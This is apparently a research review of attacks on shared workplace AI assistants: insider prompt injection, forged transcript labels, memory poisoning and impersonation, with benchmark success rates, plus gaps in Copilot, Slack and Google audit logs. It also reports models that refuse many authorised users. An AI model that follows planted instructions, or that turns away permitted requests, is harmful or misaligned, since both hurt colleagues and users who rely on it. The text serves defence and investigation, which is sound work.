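| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 3% | 1.9% | 6% | 1.7% |

The filter was a ProtectAI classifier that screens incoming text for prompt injection. It reduced the attack rates considerably, but the two strongest models still failed in roughly half of trials. Patlan and colleagues calculated the filtered rates by removing the attack messages that the classifier flagged. They do not report how many honest messages it would also have flagged, so the effect on other users is unknown.

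GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, resisted attacks best. It may have been bad at carrying out standing orders, since it completed only 52% of ordinary Slack tasks when three were running at once, compared with 81% for GPT-4.1. That cannot be the whole explanation, because attackers succeeded against it in about half of Airline trials. Small differences in these results deserve little weight because the paper's tables are not always consistent. GPT-4.1's attack rate on Airline is 81.3% in one table and 74% in another.

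In a second set of sessions, each session had one attack followed by five legitimate tasks. Across the four models, the attack affected at least one task in 279 of 412 sessions. In 159 of those 279, it affected at least four tasks, even though the attacker had stopped sending messages before the tasks began. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack affected at least one task in all 103 sessions and at least four tasks in 87 of them.

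Patlan and colleagues attribute this persistence to models distinguishing between roles but not between individual users, and losing track of whose instructions apply to what as the transcript fills up. They note that GPT-4.1 also got worse at legitimate tasks as the number of simultaneous tasks grew, from about 72% success with two tasks to 62% with five. But the attack explicitly told the agent to apply the rule to everyone, so an agent that accepted the rule would have applied it to all five tasks even if it remembered perfectly who had said what. The persistence shows how much damage one accepted instruction can do, but it doesn't show that the model confused its users.

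Patlan and colleagues also attacked two real products, using their own accounts on a private Discord server. Continua put the attacker's link into another user's reminder. ElizaOS, which can manage cryptocurrency, sent a transfer to the attacker's account instead of the intended one. An instruction planted on Discord also later affected a transfer requested on X. The confirmed transfers were on Sepolia, a test network whose coins are not real money. These results show that the weakness existed outside the simulation, but they do not include a success rate.

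### How much of the gap comes from the colleague?

On Slack and Workspace, both kinds of attack had the same goals but used different wording. The injection attacks used standard templates from AgentDojo, a public benchmark released in 2024. These templates worked well when the benchmark came out, but developers had more than a year to train models to resist them. The poisoning template was new, so no developer could have trained against it.

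The poisoning template also imitated part of the transcript, including turns from other speakers and system messages, so the agent saw what looked like an order from someone with more authority than a colleague. If Tom just asked the assistant under his own name to send him Priya's emails as well, his success rate might be far below 98%. An outsider who could show the model the same forged transcript might succeed as often as a colleague who used it. MURMUR did not test the new template in a document or the old one in a colleague's message, so it cannot separate the effect of the sender from the effect of the forgery.

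The attacks also differed in timing: the injection had to take effect during the task in which the agent read it, whereas the poisoning entered the conversation early and took effect during somebody's later request. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) finds that leading agents which resist attacks within a single interaction remain vulnerable when harmful content stays in the session, in memory or in a reusable skill until an unrelated request triggers it. If delay makes attacks more effective, it could do so for an outsider's document as much as for Tom's message.

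Patlan and colleagues used fixed templates for both kinds of attacker, while a real attacker would read the reply and try something else. The near-zero injection rates probably have the most room to rise, and they do not hold for all models. In the browser tests of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks were "substantially more effective" for several models, although Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 0.0%.

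*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another, each as both attacker and defender, with attackers able to respond to the defender. The attackers won 108 of 945 contests, or 11%, but results varied widely by model and scenario. In a scenario built on fabricated authority, a repeat of the experiment with 60 contests per defender saw attackers beat Gemini 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. When the defender had to protect a secret, attackers beat Opus 30 times, GPT-5.4 six times and Gemini three times. These contests have a single attacker and do not test how a model weighs several users. They suggest, however, that a rerun of MURMUR, which uses forged orders from superiors, would produce very different results across models.

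As of October 2026, there appears to be no published rerun of MURMUR's attack on models released this year. The closest work is *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in MURMUR's Slack environment without an attacker. One user tells the agent about a convention that makes sense for that user's own work, and another user later makes a related request to which the convention should not apply. In 57% of runs, the agent applied the convention anyway and changed the second user's result. The rate was 83% for conventions about what an ambiguous term means and 67% for ways of working, but only 20% for rules about transforming data, which rarely affect whether a chat message is correct.

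Tiankai Yang and colleagues designed the conventions to cause trouble if the agent reused them, and chose later tasks that it otherwise completed correctly, so their result doesn't estimate how often such errors happen in an office. It is still better evidence for identity confusion than MURMUR's own attack, because nobody forged a transcript or claimed authority. GPT-4o applied one person's rule to another person simply because the rule was in the conversation. Tom could exploit that with a convention that looks reasonable, although the demonstrated harm is a wrong result, which is much less serious than a stolen password.

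### Whose instruction should count?

Muses-Bench, a benchmark by Shu Yang and colleagues, tests whether models can apply priorities and permissions stated in the prompt. Its revised version covers 26 models. In one task, the model receives instructions from two to ten people, each with an authority level, and must choose which instructions to accept. For example, a chief executive may order the company to stop developing a product while an engineer asks the assistant to continue and post updates on a personal blog.

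The selection score, F1, is twice the number of instructions the model correctly accepts, divided by the sum of the number it accepts and the number it should accept. A model therefore loses points both for obeying the engineer and for ignoring the chief executive. A companion test has the model write the requested text and checks whether it meets requirements such as a word limit.

In the access-control task, the model guards a protected resource, such as a salary database, and the prompt lists who may see it. Unauthorised users ask for it anyway, and in some versions they claim to have permission, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who get nothing, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for. The table shows a selection of models, all released by the end of 2025.

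| Model | Choosing instructions (F1) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.5 | 87.8 | 98.6 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.1 | 83.9 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 71.4 | 80.3 | 89.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1 | 54.6 | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
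| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 |

The best language models can tell users apart, and they choose between conflicting instructions very well when the prompt tells them who outranks whom. Models can score badly by rejecting valid instructions as well as by obeying the wrong person. GPT-5.2 scored badly largely because it accepted fewer than half of the instructions it should have accepted. Separately, models can fail to follow the right person's instruction exactly. In 368 scenarios with conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to meet the senior person's requirements in 121, GPT-5.2 in 95 and Gemini 3 Pro in 40.

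There is a trade-off between protecting private information and answering authorised users. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing but refused almost 40% of authorised users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all of them but also disclosed information to many unauthorised users. A company that chose a model on only one of these measures could overlook poor performance on the other.

Persistence also pays off for the attacker against some models. Shu Yang and colleagues compared each model's first reply in a conversation with its last:

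| Model | Privacy, first reply | Privacy, last reply | Scenarios with a leak at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.9% | 99.0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.1% | 96.7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.4% | 92.6% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.6% | 77.8% | 36% |

In one transcript, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised request, then revealed a secret session identifier after the attacker gave a pretext, while still maintaining that direct access to the vault was forbidden. A test that stopped after the first refusal would have recorded a success, but Tom works alongside the assistant every day and has no reason to stop after one refusal.

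Shu Yang and colleagues repeated the access-control scenarios with the attacker alone to test whether the presence of other users explained these leaks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's final privacy score rose from 78% to 90%, but the other three models in this comparison did worse. GPT-5.2 had leaked nothing when other users were present, but it leaked in 32% of the scenarios when only the attacker was there. Shu Yang and colleagues suggest that legitimate users' requests remind these models of the policy. All four models also served authorised users better when nobody else was present, GPT-5.2 by 39 percentage points. The presence of other users can evidently make a model more careful or more confused, and it is hard to predict which without testing that model.

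### Does naming the speaker help?

Muses-Bench labels its speakers in three ways: with a phrase such as "userA says:", with a name and a colon, or with XML tags (markers in angle brackets around each person's words). The choice of style affected privacy and utility much less than the choice of model did. Every version had some kind of label, so the experiment rules out a large gain from a tidier format but doesn't measure how much better a model does with labels than without them.

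Giving the models more information about users' identities had mixed effects. In one variation, the prompt included a register of each user's verified identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy in carrying out instructions rose by 7 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be due to chance.

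Another variation gave the most junior job titles the highest authority and told the model to go by the authority level. Three of the four models did so about as accurately as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by nearly 7 points, which suggests that it still gave some weight to the titles. An impressive title in Tom's message might influence some models even when the organisation's rules give it no authority.

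Agents can also fail to follow a correct label. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents received preferences from several people, each labeled with the person it came from. The prompt gave priority to the current user's preferences and, in one benchmark, prohibited copying other users' exact choices. Some agents copied them anyway. One ordered a drink hot because another user had once ordered it that way, and attributed the choice to the current user's past preference.

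All of this assumes that the names are true. They are in Muses-Bench, because the benchmark supplies them. In a workplace product, the software records which account sent each message. If it then puts "Tom:" before his words and passes them to the model, the model receives the name as ordinary text and cannot check it against the login. If Tom's message contains text that looks like the start of a message from Priya's manager, the model sees two labels of the same kind, one from the software and one from Tom. XML tags have the same weakness, because users can type them too. MURMUR's attack template relied on this weakness, and Patlan and colleagues also found it in ElizaOS, where neither the software nor the model authenticated messages loaded from the group's history.

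Developers can reduce the risk by removing or encoding anything in a message that imitates a label. They can also give the agent the account's permanent identifier, which is harder to imitate than a display name, though the agent has to check it every time. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents, partly over Discord. One researcher copied the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel they already shared, the agent noticed the different user ID and did not accept the researcher as its owner. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted the false identity. The platform had the correct identity on record both times. The study is a collection of cases and does not measure how often this kind of impersonation works.

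Even if the assistant could identify every sender perfectly, Tom could still attack under his own name, so the assistant would also need a rule about whether he may change what it does for Priya. Instead of setting such a rule, Patlan and colleagues' first attempt at a defence shows the agent only messages from people working on the same task. This stopped every attack in their tests, but it would still let Tom attack his own teammates.

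## What happens to authorship when a colleague's words enter shared memory?

Showing an agent only the messages from one task does not protect it if it also has shared memory, which stores information from one person's session for reuse in another's. A chat transcript shows the sender's name beside each message. A memory system often stores a shorter version written by a language model, and that version may omit the name.

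### From Tom's message to Priya's answer

Suppose Tom writes in a project channel, "I think we can leave freight out of the totals until the audit closes." Six weeks later, after the audit, Priya asks the assistant what a different contract will cost.

| Step | What the assistant has | What can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Tom's words, with his account, the time and the channel | Nothing yet |
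| Summary | "The team leaves freight out of totals" | Tom's name, "I think", the audit |
| Stored memory | That sentence, perhaps with the date the system saved it | The date Tom wrote it, the project, any older entry it replaced |
| Retrieval | The sentence, among others that match Priya's question | Details that the software stores but does not pass to the model |
| Answer to Priya | A total without freight | Any sign that the assistant applied a rule |

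Priya gets a wrong total and has no reason to look for Tom's message. She needed more than his name, because if the stored sentence had kept "Tom said" but left out the mention of the audit, the assistant could still have applied an expired rule to the wrong contract.

Many memory systems lose these details because their designers had a single user in mind. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems use a person's ID to keep one store separate from another, and tend to settle conflicting statements by overwriting the older one. If Tom and Priya disagree in a channel, the system may keep only what the later speaker said. The benchmark tests systems with questions about simulated workplace conversations, and the right answer can depend on who is asking. The best of five memory systems answered 46% correctly, while a plain keyword search over the original messages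 answered 43% correctly and beat the other four. Scores are low partly because the benchmark includes only questions that a basic retrieval system had failed to answer, but that rule should, if anything, have hurt the keyword search.

Rewriting can also remove a speaker's doubt from the record. In tests reported in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), two memory tools always turned a tentative remark that Alice was an administrator into a statement of fact with a date attached, while a store that kept the original wording never did. An agent that read the rewritten memory granted unauthorised access in 72% of cases. Tagging the memory as unverified reduced this only to 52%.

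A memory system can attribute words to the wrong person even when the software labels them with the author's name. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated a social platform where AI agents read one another's posts, each labelled with its publisher. An attacker's agent posted a quoted conversation in which its own user expressed a preference for a certain tool. Three memory systems stored this as the preference of the victim's user, without mentioning the attacker, in 76%, 78% and 99% of the relevant entries. The quotation caused most of the confusion. Without it, the system with the 78% rate attributed 95% of entries correctly.

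Agents that retrieved a misattributed entry chose the attacker's tool more than 90% of the time, compared with about 9% when the entry was correctly attributed, which is roughly the rate expected from random choice among ten tools. This seems to conflict with *Manufactured Confidence*, which reports that the source gave no protection. The results may differ because the statements were of different kinds. An agent has good reason to ignore a stranger's taste in tools, but a remark about who is an administrator could be true whoever made it. If so, keeping Tom's name on an entry would help when the system might otherwise mistake his preference for Priya's, but would help much less when the entry is a false claim about the company.

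Text planted in shared memory may be copied into other entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems and found all of them susceptible to poisoning. Planted text could survive word for word, in rewritten form or in fragments. It could also spread when an agent retrieved the instruction, acted on it, and saved a record of its work that included the instruction. If Tom planted the original and that second record came from Priya's session, deleting Tom's entry would leave hers in place, with her name and a later date on it.

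Some designs keep more of the history. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) stores the original messages, linked to their sources, alongside the summaries, but it depends on the system having the right names to begin with. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that the platform, not the model, should record each memory's source, trust level and later changes.

### A false claim inside a successful record

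If memory can make a colleague's claim look like common knowledge, the same claim should persuade more often from memory than from the colleague directly. In November 2026, Ahn and Chang tested this with teams of AI agents in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*. They call the attack Multi-Agent Insider Memory Poisoning Attack (MIMPA).

Three agents answer a multiple-choice question separately, read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. If the team is right, the system saves the whole discussion. Before a later question, it shows all three agents the three most similar saved discussions and tells them that each one ended in a verified success.

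One of the agents is malicious. It knows a future question and the wrong answer it wants the team to give, but not the right one. It cannot access the memory directly. During up to three of the ten earlier questions, it answers honestly and adds a note containing a false claim. The note applies only to the future question, so it rarely affects the current answer, and the system saves it with everything else.

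Ahn and Chang measured how often the attack switched the team to the chosen wrong answer, counting only questions that the team answered correctly without an attack. The main experiments used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model. MMLU-Pro has questions that agents can often work out for themselves, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedMCQA comes from medical entrance exams.

| Condition | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MedMCQA |
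|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious agent makes the claim directly | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| Claim in memory, malicious agent absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Claim in memory, malicious agent present and pointing to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| As above, counting only attacks that an auditor missed | 15.7% | 45.8% | 67.2% |

When a harmless agent replaced the attacker, nobody in the later discussion argued for the wrong answer, but the memory alone still misled the team on more than half of the TruthfulQA questions. In one MMLU-Pro case, with the attacker present, an honest agent calculated the correct price of $4,210.78 and then chose $4,738.42 because the saved note matched the question. When the attacker made the same claim directly, an honest agent dismissed it as an arithmetic error.

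This memory stored discussions verbatim, so the attack worked without a summary removing the author's name. The team's success was evidence for its final answer, but the system presented the whole discussion as part of that success. Removing the name would presumably make the problem worse, though the experiment did not test that separately.

The two conditions also differ in more than the claim's apparent source. Honest agents saw the note in memory before they first answered, possibly in several copies, but they saw a direct claim only after committing to an answer. Timing and repetition may explain some of the gap.

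The attack's success also depended on the design of the memory. Ahn and Chang repeated the test with G-Memory, a system that organises past work and extracts general lessons from it. The full attack succeeded on only 22% to 40% of questions, largely because the system retrieved the poisoned discussion less often. Memory does not always add credibility: on TruthfulQA, memory without the attacker present worked 14% of the time, compared with 25% for making the claim directly.

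A larger model offered no protection in the basic design. With Gemma 4 31B, direct claims succeeded on at most 8% of questions, while the full attack succeeded on 88% to 93%. These agents were better at rejecting a teammate's false claim but worse at rejecting it when it appeared in a record of past success.

The auditor was a separate model that read the three discussions where the attacker planted its note and the later one where the team used it. Ahn and Chang counted an attack as stopped if the auditor flagged any of the four. On the medical questions it flagged a planting discussion in only 3% of cases, probably because it could not recognise the false medical claim. The auditor ran afterwards, so the team had already given its wrong answer in some of the "stopped" attacks. Ahn and Chang ran it only on discussions that contained an attack, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

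### What carries over to a human colleague

Ahn and Chang's insider is an AI agent that follows an instruction to deceive its team on questions with four options and a known answer. Tom is a person in an office, where questions seldom take that form.

The malicious agent's route into memory applies fairly well to Tom, because the agent needed only the right to take part in the team's work, and Tom has that. He could do a good job on one project while leaving a misleading remark in its notes. If the assistant later offers those notes to Priya as an example of how the company handles such projects, she may give the remark more weight than if she had heard it from Tom. He would probably still be around to point her to it.

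The success rates may not carry over to an office. An office has no answer key, so an assistant could not save only the discussions that ended correctly. It would need some other sign of success, such as a closed ticket or a manager's approval, and it is an open question whether those signs lend as much credibility. The malicious agent also knew the exact question in advance, whereas Tom has to guess at Priya's wording.

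Retrieval was also easy in a memory built from ten earlier tasks. Ahn and Chang calculate the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen tasks is among the three most similar to the later question:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{7}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} \approx 70.8\%$$

With a thousand earlier tasks, the same calculation gives about 0.9%. Tom would not choose at random. The malicious agent chose by topic and hit one of the three in 96% of cases, but Tom would face far more competing text than the agent did.

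People also read project notes. A co-worker who noticed an odd remark about a future question might ask Tom what he meant. The experiment had no human readers, and the honest agents had no history with the malicious one that might have made them wary.

### Contamination without an attacker

An assistant can carry one person's words into another person's work when nobody means any harm. Tiankai Yang and colleagues, whose Slack test found GPT-4o applying one user's conventions to another, call this unintentional cross-user contamination. They distinguish three types:

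- *Semantic*: the assistant adopts someone's meaning for a term. One user counts microbiology cultures as lab tests, and a later user who asks for the most frequent lab tests gets a different list.
- *Transformation*: it adopts someone's way of processing data, such as rounding costs to whole numbers.
- *Procedural*: it adopts someone's way of working. One user leaves messages containing links out of a count, and a later user's ranking of the most active colleagues leaves them out too.

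The Slack test used a shared conversation as its memory. The other design, used in an agent called EHRAgent, stores each past question with background knowledge and the code that answered it, then retrieves similar cases as examples. Tiankai Yang and colleagues tested it on two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU.

| Data | Memory | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall | Overall after clean-up |
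|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Stored cases | 59% | 69% | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| eICU | Stored cases | 89% | 67% | 64% | 71% | 33% |
| Slack | Shared conversation | 83% | 20% | 67% | 57% | 6% |

The clean-up method has a language model rewrite each interaction before it enters memory. The model keeps facts and reusable steps, removes personal preferences and local rules, and saves nothing if it cannot separate the two. This worked well on conversations, but in the hospital databases it cleaned the text and did not change the stored code, so a rounding rule could be gone from the description but still run in the code. Procedural contamination was the hardest to remove, falling only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III, because a way of working shapes the whole program, not just one line.

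On eICU, 98% of the failures before clean-up were wrong answers. The rest produced no answer, which would at least have alerted the user. On MIMIC-III, where the database is more complicated and borrowed code broke more often, 41% of failures produced no answer.

The test set was small, with 34 hand-written conventions across the three datasets. Still, the results show that an ordinary remark can change someone else's result, which matters if Tom has to explain himself.

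Suppose he tells the shared assistant to ignore orders under €500 when adding up spending, and Priya's next report comes out too low. Tom says that his team always works that way and that he never meant the rule for her. He may be telling the truth. If he is lying, his message could still be word for word the same. An investigator's problem can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{malice} \mid \text{message})}{P(\text{innocence} \mid \text{message})} = \frac{P(\text{malice})}{P(\text{innocence})} \times \frac{P(\text{message} \mid \text{malice})}{P(\text{message} \mid \text{innocence})}.$$

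If honest and malicious colleagues are equally likely to write such a message, the last fraction is 1 and the message is no evidence of intent either way. The investigator would have to judge intent from other facts, such as whether Tom's team really uses the rule and whether he knew about Priya's report. This difficulty would remain even with a perfect record of who wrote the message.

The excuse can cover a low total, but hardly a rule that sends Tom copies of Priya's private files. It also weakens as the planted text becomes more specific. Ahn and Chang's malicious agent described the future question in its note, which is hard to explain innocently. When they cut the note to the false claim alone, success on TruthfulQA fell from 80% to 57%. That test kept the retrieved discussions the same, so it doesn't measure any loss from a vaguer note being harder to find. Tom may therefore have to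 choose between a note that works reliably and one he can explain.

### False memories from outside

An attacker can poison a memory without being a colleague. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) study what they call sleeper memory poisoning. An attacker puts instructions in a document or web page, and when a user asks the assistant to read it, the assistant saves a false memory about that user, which goes unused until a later conversation makes it relevant. A typical entry might record that the user wants exported files sent to a particular address. The entry appears to come from the user, so the real author's name is missing from the start.

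The table covers assistants that manage their own memory. Its last column gives the share of related tasks in which an agent acted as the attacker intended when the false memory was in its context.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false memory about how to act | Acted on it in a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 89% | 80% |
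| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 81% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 67% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 7% | 60% |

The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes the range in the last column as a share of successful injections, but the results count only cases where the memory reached the model. When a separate program manages the memory, the success rate across all stages combined falls to between 3% and 66% on related agent tasks, depending on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT saved the false memory 24 times, Claude 24 and Kimi 22. They chose attacks that had already succeeded, so these results confirm that the weakness exists in real products but do not measure how common it is.

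Tom could plant the same text in a file the team already uses, and Pulipaka and colleagues list shared workspace files among the possible carriers. With a shared assistant he may not need a document, because he can state his rule in an ordinary session and let the system store it for everyone. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the sleeper attack changed one user's memory at a time.

Knowing the office also helps an attacker at the retrieval stage. When the planted entry was a false preference or belief, the memory manager retrieved it for 90% to 95% of related questions but only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones.

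Tom's account may also help him get past defences that mark outside content. In one such defence, the developer put warning tags around external documents and told the assistant not to form memories from them. GPT-5.5 then saved false preferences and beliefs 5% of the time, down from nearly 100%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still saved them 79% of the time. Tags for outside material would not cover Tom's wiki page. Tagging colleagues' writing as well would stop the assistant from learning from the team, unless someone reviewed the text before it entered memory.

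Pulipaka and colleagues did not compare attacks by colleagues with attacks by outsiders, so the size of Tom's advantage is unknown. Using his own account also makes him easier to trace, because the original page or message carries his name. But the memory entry that misleads Priya's assistant may describe the rule as her own preference, so she would have to doubt her own settings before she thought to look for his page or message.

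## Can an organisation trace the harm back to the person who caused it?

If Priya begins to doubt her assistant, somebody has to trace the damage back to the text that caused it, and the text back to a person. Suppose the assistant has sent the supplier a wrong figure. To explain the error, an investigator needs six pieces of evidence, which are often in different records.

| Evidence | Where it may be | Why it may be missing or wrong |
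|---|---|---|
| The harmful output or action | The sent email, changed file or saved chat | Someone deleted it, or its storage period ended |
| The request behind it | The user's chat history | As above, or the log has only an ID number for the prompt |
| Every item the model read | A log written by the retrieval software | The product has no such log, or the log has gaps |
| The version of each item at that moment | Version history or saved edits | The product kept only the latest version |
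| The account that wrote the text | The author listed for that version | The author pasted the text from elsewhere, or an app wrote it |
| The person using the account | Login records, network address, device | Someone stole the session, or several people share the account |

A company with good records can still fail to identify anyone, because small gaps add up. If each of the six pieces of evidence had an independent 90% chance of surviving, the investigator would have all six in $0.9^6 \approx 53\%$ of cases. Real gaps are not independent, because one setting can remove several records at once.

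An organisation can sometimes start with whoever received the information. If the assistant leaks Priya's data in a reply to Tom, as in Bhatt and colleagues' example of the coded meeting date, Tom is an obvious person to question. But when a wrong figure is sent to a supplier, knowing who received it doesn't help identify who caused the error.

### Priya's name in the log

The assistant sent the email from Priya's session with Priya's permissions, so an ordinary log lists the email under her account. Records of AI use also name the user. According to Microsoft, Copilot's audit records include who used Copilot, the time and application, and the files or messages Copilot opened. Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events* lists the user as the "actor" for actions that Gemini, Google's assistant, starts or helps with.

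Some logs also record what the assistant did. According to Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*, when Slackbot, Slack's built-in assistant, edits a shared page for someone, the entry marks Slackbot as the acting agent and gives the location of the related conversation. An investigator can use this to separate what Priya did herself from what the assistant did for her, and to find the request behind the edit. Google added a comparable entry for Gmail messages that Gemini reads on a user's behalf, as described in *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025). But none of these fields identifies Tom, because he took no part in the session.

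Even an accurate log can make an innocent person look guilty. Glean, which sells workplace search software, tells customers that Google's logs may show one employee downloading thousands of files in a short time because Glean's indexing software has to impersonate a Workspace user to read the files. Google lists that user as the actor. Google's *Drive log events* lists a field for this kind of impersonation, along with the application's name, so an investigator can avoid the mistake by checking it.

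Copilot's records could shift suspicion away from Priya. For each item Copilot opened, a field shows whether Microsoft detected a "cross prompt injection attack", its term for indirect injection. If Microsoft had flagged Tom's wiki page, the investigator would know to look there, but a missing flag would be much weaker evidence that the page was harmless, because an attack can get past the classifier, as EchoLeak did.

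### What Slack AI's citations left out

Priya would probably start by checking the sources the assistant cited. Citations didn't help in the August 2024 Slack AI demonstration, because the false error notice cited only the developer's private channel and not the attacker's channel. The attacker's message also didn't appear on the first page of search results, though other messages about API keys did. PromptArmor called the attack "very difficult to trace" and said Slack AI should have cited every message that contributed to the answer.

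In the phishing version, the citation did lead to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor called the citation behaviour "fairly stochastic", meaning it seemed partly random. Two examples are too few to confirm that, and the two answers differed in content. The first combined the attacker's wording with a key from the private channel, while everything harmful in the second came from the attacker. Slack AI may have tended to cite the sources of facts but not of instructions.

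Slack's staff seem to have relied on a citation when they first dismissed PromptArmor's report, because they pointed to a public channel "as shown in the reference". But a link to a channel cannot show whether the assistant took information from it or obeyed an instruction in it. Slack now tells customers only that AI responses "may include citations".

A model that writes its own citations generates them in the same way as the rest of its answer, after reading everything it retrieved, including the attacker's text. It can leave out a source by mistake, and a planted instruction might influence which sources it lists. PromptArmor could observe only Slack AI's answers, not how the product generated citations, but the omission is the kind of error to expect when a model writes its own.

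In a retrieval log, the search software records each item it passes to the model. It does this before the model writes anything, so the item's text should not affect the record. Google (2024) introduced such a log for Drive, its file storage service, with a separate entry for each file that Gemini reads to answer a query.

However, the log lists everything the model read without showing which passages led to the wrong figure. If Priya's request brought up twenty passages, the investigator could run it again with one passage removed at a time and see when the wrong figure disappears. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the investigator would need to repeat each test, and ten runs per passage would mean two hundred runs. The investigator would also need the old text of every passage and, ideally, the same model. Copilot's records can include the model's name and version, but that model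 may no longer be available.

### The files missing from Copilot's audit log

A retrieval log is useful only if it is complete, and Copilot's had a gap for at least part of 2025. In July, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without listing it in the audit record, depending on how the user phrased the request. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could cause the omission on purpose, but it could also happen by chance. This suggests that the record depended partly on something other than the retrieval step.

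Korman reported the problem on 4 July, and Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". It declined to give the flaw a number in the public catalogue of security flaws, saying that customers did not have to do anything to receive the fix. It also told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. He objected that some companies, such as those subject to health privacy law, might be relying on incomplete records without knowing it. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the same problem a year before.

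There is little doubt about the gap itself, although the account of what Microsoft told Korman comes from Korman, whose employer sells monitoring software. Tony Redmond (2025) wrote in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that the records now contain details of the SharePoint files (documents in Microsoft's file-sharing service) that Copilot reviewed for an answer. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had told neither the affected customers nor the public.

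Korman was mainly worried about an insider who uses Copilot to read files secretly. In Priya's case, the gap could have removed Tom's page from the list of items the model read, so the investigator would have had no reason to open it. Korman discusses only the user's own wording, so it is unclear whether planted text could have had the same effect. Records from before the fix may still be incomplete.

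A second gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) found that the tool failed to log certain administrative changes from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These included changes to the sharing and authentication of agents, so a company might be unable to find out who had given more people access to an agent.

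### What the three products record

The table compares the logging that Microsoft, Slack and Google describe in their documentation. Their lists of logged events and fields are not exhaustive, so a product may record more than the table shows.

| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Slack | Google Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | ID numbers in the audit record; other tools can show the text | Enterprise exports include conversations with Slackbot | Saved separately from the activity logs |
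| Items the assistant read | Files, emails and messages | Reads by outside AI apps; no listed event for the messages behind Slack's own AI search answers | Drive files and Gmail messages, with an exception for the file the user has open |
| Edits and deletions | No file version among the listed fields | Message edits and deletions only if the company chooses to save them; the log covers edits to canvases (shared pages) | Drive log covers both |
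| Storage period | 180 days for non-Microsoft AI apps; no period given for Copilot's own records | Messages for the life of the workspace by default on paid plans | Six months for activity logs; longer for many chats |
| Plan | Part of the standard audit service | Audit logs on Enterprise plans only | Depends on edition |

Slack's documentation lists an event for an outside AI app reading a channel, but none for Slack's own AI search reading messages. An investigator might therefore learn more about what an outside app read than about what Slack's search read. The organisation can export its members' search queries, but Slack says the export goes back only 90 days, and a query does not show which messages the model received.

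Slack's default settings also make it hard to recover an old version of a message. Slack normally keeps messages indefinitely but keeps no log of edits or deletions, according to *Manage Data Retention*, a training page from Slack's owner, Salesforce. If Tom edits his message to make it harmless after Priya's assistant has read it, an export will contain only the edited version. A company can choose to save edits. A legal hold, an order to preserve material for a possible court case, also saves them regardless of the company's settings, but a hold that begins after Tom's edit cannot recover an original that Slack didn't save.

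According to Slack, deleting a channel destroys its messages and their revisions, whatever the retention settings. On an Enterprise plan, the audit log records when channels are created and deleted. The investigator might therefore find that Tom created a public channel and that somebody later deleted it, but would not be able to read what he posted there.

Google's Drive log records when Gemini reads content on a user's behalf, except when that content is in the file the user has open in the web version of Drive. This exception matters most in shared documents. If Bob attacked Alice through their co-written document in Drive, then going by Google's description, the log would record Gemini reading her private file but would show only that she had opened the shared document. Like the Slack AI citation, the log would identify the source of the secret but not the instruction that exposed it.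 An investigator could still find Bob's change by checking the edits to the document.

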